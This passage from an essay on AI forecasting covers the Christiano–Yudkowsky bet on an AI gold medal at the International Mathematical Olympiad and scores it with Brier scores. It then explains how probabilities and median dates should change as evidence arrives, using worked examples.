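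Christiano and Yudkowsky avoided this problem at least once. In late 2021 they discussed when AI could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Yudkowsky heard that Metaculus gave it about an 8% chance by 2025 and said his own probability was at least 16%. Christiano started below 4%, then raised his figure to 8% after looking through past contests and noticing how often four correct answers out of six are enough for gold. In February 2022 he published both forecasts in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*.

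They didn't bet money. Christiano proposed that Yudkowsky would gain one "bit" of credit if AI won gold and that he himself would gain about an eighth of a bit if it didn't. The amounts come from the ratios of their probabilities:

log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1 and log₂(0.92/0.84) ≈ 0.13.

Yudkowsky had given only a minimum of 16%, so Christiano treated that as his exact forecast. Christiano invited him to name a higher figure, which would have earned Yudkowsky more credit if he was right and lost him more if he was wrong.

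On 19 July 2025, an OpenAI researcher announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level on that year's International Math Olympiad problems (Willison, 2025, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*). It had worked under the contestants' rules, in two sessions of four and a half hours with no tools or internet. Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later.

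Even this bet was somewhat ambiguous. Yudkowsky had spoken of the ability existing by the end of 2025, while Christiano had meant an AI built before the contest, as he explained on the play-money market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. OpenAI made its announcement a few days after the contest, so its model almost certainly met both conditions.

Christiano made a second forecast that turned out better. According to the market's page, he gave AI a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem in any contest from 2022 to 2025. He would have preferred to choose the hardest problem after seeing each paper, but he wrote down a rule in advance. It picked problem 6, or problem 3 in certain cases, such as when problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. In 2024 a DeepMind system solved problem 6, which only five contestants had solved. But problem 6 was algebra that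 year and problem 3 was combinatorics, so the rule picked problem 3, which the system hadn't solved. In 2025 neither company's system solved problem 6. Without the written rule, people could still be arguing about whether the 2024 result counted.

A common way to grade a probability is the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question it is

(*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is the forecast and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Here are the scores for several forecasts of an Olympiad gold by 2025:

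| Forecaster | Probability | Brier score | Score if AI had not won gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 2.3% | 0.95 | 0.001 |
| Christiano | 8% | 0.85 | 0.006 |
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 0.71 | 0.026 |
| Play-money market, soon after opening | 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 |

Yudkowsky did better than Christiano, but both did worse than a coin toss. Each thought that AI would probably fail.

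The result of one question is also weak evidence about who forecasts better. Yudkowsky had given the outcome twice the probability that Christiano had, so someone who started with even odds on whose forecasts to trust should now favour Yudkowsky two to one. About eight similar questions on which AI failed would bring the odds back to even. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the better forecaster would take, on average, about 87 such questions if Yudkowsky's 16% was right for all of them, or about 106 if Christiano's 8% was.

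Christiano thought even a two-to-one update might be too much. A reader objected that neither man had spent much effort on the question, and Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable to update very little.

### The argument over Yudkowsky's record

Christiano had wanted many more bets, and in 2021 he offered to bet Yudkowsky on any topic in AI, science or technology. He was annoyed that Yudkowsky had described believers in gradual progress as the kind of people who get "caught flatfooted" by AlphaGo and GPT-3. Christiano thought both had surprised Yudkowsky more than they had surprised him. He said that in discussions inside OpenAI he had given at least a 25% chance that larger language models would work as well as they did, but he didn't present this as evidence that should convince others, since they couldn't check it.

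Their argument about Go shows how hard it is to settle such a question afterwards. Christiano said that Go programs had improved by about one "stone", a unit of playing strength, every year from 1980 to 2015. He first thought that DeepMind's programs were about five years ahead of this trend, then said ten after checking. Yudkowsky suspected that someone had searched the past for a measure that made the result look predictable. Christiano replied that his graph dated from 2014, before AlphaGo. That answers the suspicion about the graph but doesn't show what either man had expected.

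Yudkowsky gave several reasons for leaving so few forecasts that anyone can score. He expected business as usual until the world began to end quite suddenly, while Christiano expected growth to stay smooth even as it ended the world. Both would extend the same straight trend lines for the next few years, so they would rarely disagree about anything they could check soon. Yudkowsky also thought that the important events were new abilities, and that nobody knew how to predict these from smooth graphs.

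These are fair reasons for making few forecasts, but having few on record limits what Yudkowsky can claim afterwards. As Christiano pointed out, if the two of them expect the same things to happen over the next five years, Yudkowsky can't later present those years as evidence for his view. When two theories give an event the same probability, the event doesn't favor either theory.

In late 2021 Yudkowsky said that AGI would probably arrive well before 2050, and within months one of Metaculus's median dates for AGI moved from 2052 to 2035. Some of his supporters thought he deserved a little credit for this. A critic objected that he had given no probabilities and had never competed on the site. A simpler objection is that the Metaculus forecast could itself be wrong. If AGI arrives in 2060, both Yudkowsky and the forecasters who moved towards him will have been wrong.

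One of Yudkowsky's defenders rightly pointed out that some people were inconsistent, because they refused to count his successes as too vague but accepted Garfinkel's list of his failures, many of which were just as vague. If only dated forecasts with probabilities count, very few of his successes or failures remain. His 2001 forecast of a singularity by 2020 was clearly wrong, and his 2021 forecast about the Olympiad was better than Christiano's, but two results are too few to show whether he is a good forecaster.

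A long record can mislead too. Yudkowsky noted that sceptics who keep saying "not in the next few years" are right most of the time, because any given event arrives in only one year. Suppose an invention arrives in the thirtieth year, and a forecaster says "not within five years" at the start of every year, including the thirtieth. She is right 25 times out of 30 (83%) but never gives any warning. Scoring her on how early she changed her mind would be more informative than counting her correct forecasts.

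### When a probability should change

A forecaster who expects her probability to be higher next year should raise it now. Otherwise, she is ignoring something she already believes. Of course, she can still expect that news will change her mind, but the possible rises and falls have to balance:

P(now) = P(news) × P(after the news) + P(no news) × P(after no news).

Christiano's Olympiad forecast can be used to check this. He wrote in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. He gave the gold medal an 8% chance, so his probability if AI didn't win one should have been

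(0.25 − 0.08 × 0.40) / 0.92 ≈ 23.7%.

The unlikely news would have raised his probability by 15 points, and its likely absence would have lowered it by just over one. Publishing the 40% in advance also made it harder for him to decide in July 2025 that gold medals didn't matter after all.

Yudkowsky tried to follow this rule after GPT-4 surprised him. He told Patel that he had allowed for more surprises in the same direction, so that he wouldn't predictably keep updating the same way "like an idiot".

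The rule also limits how often a low probability should become a high one. If a forecaster's probabilities are sound, something she gives a 10% chance should rise to 50% at some point no more than one time in five, because 0.10/0.50 is 20%. In 2015 the AI researcher Alex Irpan gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2045, and in 2020 he raised this to 50%. One such jump doesn't show that his first estimate was too low. If most forecasters who said 10% end up at 50%, their first estimates were probably too low, although they all read the same news, so their revisions aren't independent.

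### When a median should slip

The rule applies to probabilities and not to median dates, which can properly move later year after year. Suppose that a forecaster thinks AI has a constant 5% chance of crossing the threshold in any year in which it hasn't already done so. The chance of a crossing within *n* years is

1 − 0.95ⁿ,

which passes 50% in the fourteenth year. If nothing happens and she learns nothing else, her forecast changes like this:

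| End of year, with no crossing so far | Median date | Chance of a crossing by the end of 2046 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2040 | 64% |
| 2031 | 2045 | 54% |
| 2036 | 2050 | 40% |

She hasn't made a mistake, even though her median moves one year later every year and critics may say that she always puts AI 14 years away. In 2026 there was a 95% chance that her median would move a year later in 2027, and a 5% chance that the crossing would happen first. Her chance of a crossing by 2046 was just over 64% at the end of 2026. A year later it will be 100% if the crossing has happened and about 62% if it hasn't. Weighting those by 5% and 95% gives just over 64% again. The expected change in her average date is also zero, because the small chance of a very early arrival balances the likely one-year delay.

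So a receding date doesn't by itself show that a forecaster is biased. It has to be compared with the rate her own curve implies. With a constant yearly chance, the date should move back one year per year, and with Davidson's formula it should move back two. A forecaster who moves her date back three years in one year under either assumption must have learned something discouraging or changed her mind.

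Forecasters also tend to misjudge what a quiet period means. *Thoughts on short timelines* argued in late 2018 that there had been no breakthrough comparable to AlphaGo since March 2016, and that this counted against early dates because there should have been ground-breaking progress all the time if AGI were less than ten years away. The reasoning is sound if a quiet period is less likely when AGI is near. But in June 2017 Google researchers had published the transformer, the design behind GPT-4 and almost every later language model. The period seemed quiet only because few people yet knew how important that paper was.

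Yudkowsky says AI progress was faster than he expected from 2015 to 2017 and slower than he expected in 2019 and 2020. A forecaster with sound probabilities should expect surprises in both directions, whereas Christiano says his most obvious error was always expecting things to be slower than they were. But Yudkowsky published no yearly forecasts, so nobody can tell whether his surprises balanced. OpenAI also released GPT-3 in 2020, one of the years he found slow.

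Anna already knows that her median should move to about 2040 if 2028 ends without human-level AI and she learns nothing else. If she writes 2045 instead, she should write down what she learned that explains the extra five years.
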